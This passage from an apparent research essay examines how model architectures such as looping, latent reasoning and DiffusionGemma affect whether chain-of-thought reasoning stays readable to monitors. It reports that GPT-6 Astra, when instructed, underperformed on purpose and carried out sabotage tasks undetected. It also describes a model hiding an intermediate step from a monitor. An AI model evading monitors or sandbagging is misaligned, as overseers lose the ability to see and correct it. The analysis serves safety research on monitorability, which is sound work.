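A looped transformer sends a token's internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. This adds computation without adding weights. Raising the number of loops is easier than building a model with more layers, but a looped model need not be unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers.

Latent reasoning replaces the text of a model's reasoning with its internal states. COCONUT, a research design from Meta, feeds the last layer's state directly back into the first layer as the next "thought". This appeals to designers because each step can carry much more information. The smallest Gemma 3 model picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token holds at most 18 bits. The model's internal state is 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much.

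A search that scored only performance might therefore favor latent reasoning. But models learn to reason in human language from an enormous amount of human text, and learning to reason without it would probably take a lot of further training. A search that tests candidates with short training runs could easily miss the benefit.

Some changes add much more depth than they seem to. In one proposed looped design, the passes share the memory that attention reads from, so an early pass can use what the final pass computed for previous tokens. An unreadable path can then run through every token in the text, so an engineer who checked only that the model loops twice would underestimate the added depth.

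### Depth as a constraint in a search

A search can calculate a candidate's depth before training it, because depth depends on the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will run, not on the weights. It could then reject any design above a limit, just as ASI-Arch rejects designs that fail its causality test. With a limit of 6,000 and the example's width and text length, a design could have up to 69 layers, or 34 layers run twice.

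The program calculates upper bounds, so it may reject an acceptable design but should not pass one that is too deep, provided it has a formula for every operation in the design. Someone has to work out the formula for each new operation by hand, which would be a nuisance in a search where agents invent operations. An agent that can edit the training script could also start sending gradients through the tokens without changing the layout, so engineers would have to check the script too.

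The limit would matter for searches that agents have already run. ASI-Arch and the later search by Liu and colleagues both started from relatives of DeltaNet, and Sheffield and colleagues find that this family has moderately more depth than a standard transformer.

The measure can raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a small normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 to the model's depth, for a total of 12,200. But a run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hide any reasoning worth worrying about. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

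Measuring NLS depth also misses some losses of readability. A model's chain of thought can turn into gibberish during reinforcement learning while its NLS depth stays the same. Developers can also train a model to do several steps in one pass instead of writing them out, which shortens the text without changing the depth. And once agents have very deep hidden reasoning, letting them exchange internal states instead of text may add little depth but make the group harder to oversee.

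The most important gap for architecture search is that a better model can do more within the same depth. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November 2026 paper by an OpenAI team that included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity before fine-tuning and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

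Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so a search that lowers the loss at fixed depth may still reduce how much a model needs to write down. In a December post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link and asks all leading developers to publish both figures. The hospital's detector might survive a search because it made no difference to the score, but readable reasoning is less likely to survive if improving the score erodes it.

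### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought the subject to a wide audience. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI used it in part of the model, and it is attractive because it can reduce the computing needed for each request.

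OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

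OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But if any of those flags depended on reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures alongside the limits of monitoring.

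Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about the architecture was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", again if true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all.

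Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He wrote that the depth of its leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than changes in architecture.

The comparison with GPT-4 allows for a larger jump in depth than it seems to, because GPT-4 was not Astra's immediate predecessor. If the models just before Astra had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth, Astra could be three times as deep as them and still satisfy Pachocki's statement. Sheffield and colleagues consider a twofold or threefold increase possible. That is far less depth than latent reasoning could add, but more than several years of ordinary scaling would.

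It isn't clear how much the architecture contributed to the fall in monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to smarter models rather than architecture. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, similarly says that looping doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model would also need to write less. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

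The November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity. But the most dramatic figure in the debate measures control over the chain of thought, on which Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. The November study linked that ability to reinforcement learning and model-written data, so I would hesitate to attribute this part of the change to looping. Separating the causes would require comparing a looped model with an unlooped one that has the same training and perplexity.

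People chose Astra's design, so the case is not evidence of how an automated search behaves. But a search that scored designs on efficiency and accuracy would favor looping for the same efficiency that attracted OpenAI, without measuring any loss of readable text.

### DiffusionGemma

A new architecture can look much less transparent than it turns out to be. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, writes in blocks of 256 tokens instead of one token at a time from left to right. It fills each block with random tokens, then revises the whole block up to 48 times before starting the next. Each revision passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next revision. The vectors aren't text, so each revision can lengthen the path of computation that can't be read as text.

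Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated a depth of up to 608,016. That is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut its depth to about a third.)

They then tested whether people could read the vectors after all. The model calculates each one from its current guesses:

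$$s = p_1 e_1 + p_2 e_2 + \dots + p_V e_V$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that token $k$ belongs in that position, $e_k$ is the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the result is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog". A reader could list the model's guesses, as long as the model isn't using the thousands of tiny probabilities to carry other information.

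The model apparently does little hidden reasoning in its intermediate guesses. Engels and colleagues removed the information from every guess with a probability below 3%, and the model did just as well on coding, math and science tests. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining guesses matched or resembled a token that ended up in or near the same position. If these guesses count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The two models were also about equally easy to monitor in a set of tests.

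The result has limits. Long answers span many blocks, and the model passes only text from one block to the next, so much of its reasoning in those tests was sequential anyway. The final text can also leave out a step. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In one successful run, the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor that read only the finished answer would miss the 3.

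Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because it did not learn its vectors from human text. They also doubt that this kind of analysis will keep working as models grow. A search that limited NLS depth would reject the design, while one that accepted the vectors as readable might keep it. Researchers could check a search's finalists as in the experiment, by restricting the vectors to a few likely words and seeing whether the model gets worse. This tests whether the safety property survives in function, but it requires a trained model.

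The comparison also shows why a search should calculate depth rather than rely on rules of thumb. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had concluded from one example that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than models without experts. But the Gemma 4 model behind DiffusionGemma has experts, and its depth bound of 21,235 is well above the 13,750 for a slightly larger Gemma 4 model without experts.

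### Disclosure and the cost of staying monitorable

Outsiders can't check most claims about depth because companies keep their architectures secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish three things:

- **Depth.** Companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, possibly through interviews with employees rather than access to the design.
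- **Evidence on monitorability.** They would share test results about every six months, and outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments.
- **A policy.** Each company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Including prototypes makes sense for architecture search because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before scaling it up. The proposal also covers what measuring depth would miss. In one suggested test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor.

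Companies have endorsed some of this in principle. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office.

It is harder to decide how much performance a developer should give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Greater depth can make a model cheaper to run, so a company that refuses it may fall behind one that doesn't. According to Constantin, Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. OpenAI says in its system card that it won't let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo reports that it doesn't define the limit. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on grounds of accountability that developers must not sacrifice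 scrutiny for capability.

Models can reason at length and remain monitorable. Developers have mostly lengthened reasoning by letting models write more text, which adds serial computation without adding opaque depth. A search that penalized the extra tokens would favor designs that write less. A company could avoid this by giving every candidate the same allowance for written reasoning, though a model with lower loss might still need less of it.

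Recent tests suggest that the decline is not confined to one company's architecture. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its pre-release tests of leading models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

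Training may be able to restore some of what is lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer. The stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be harder to monitor. But a looped model's architecture might still let it do the important steps before it writes anything.
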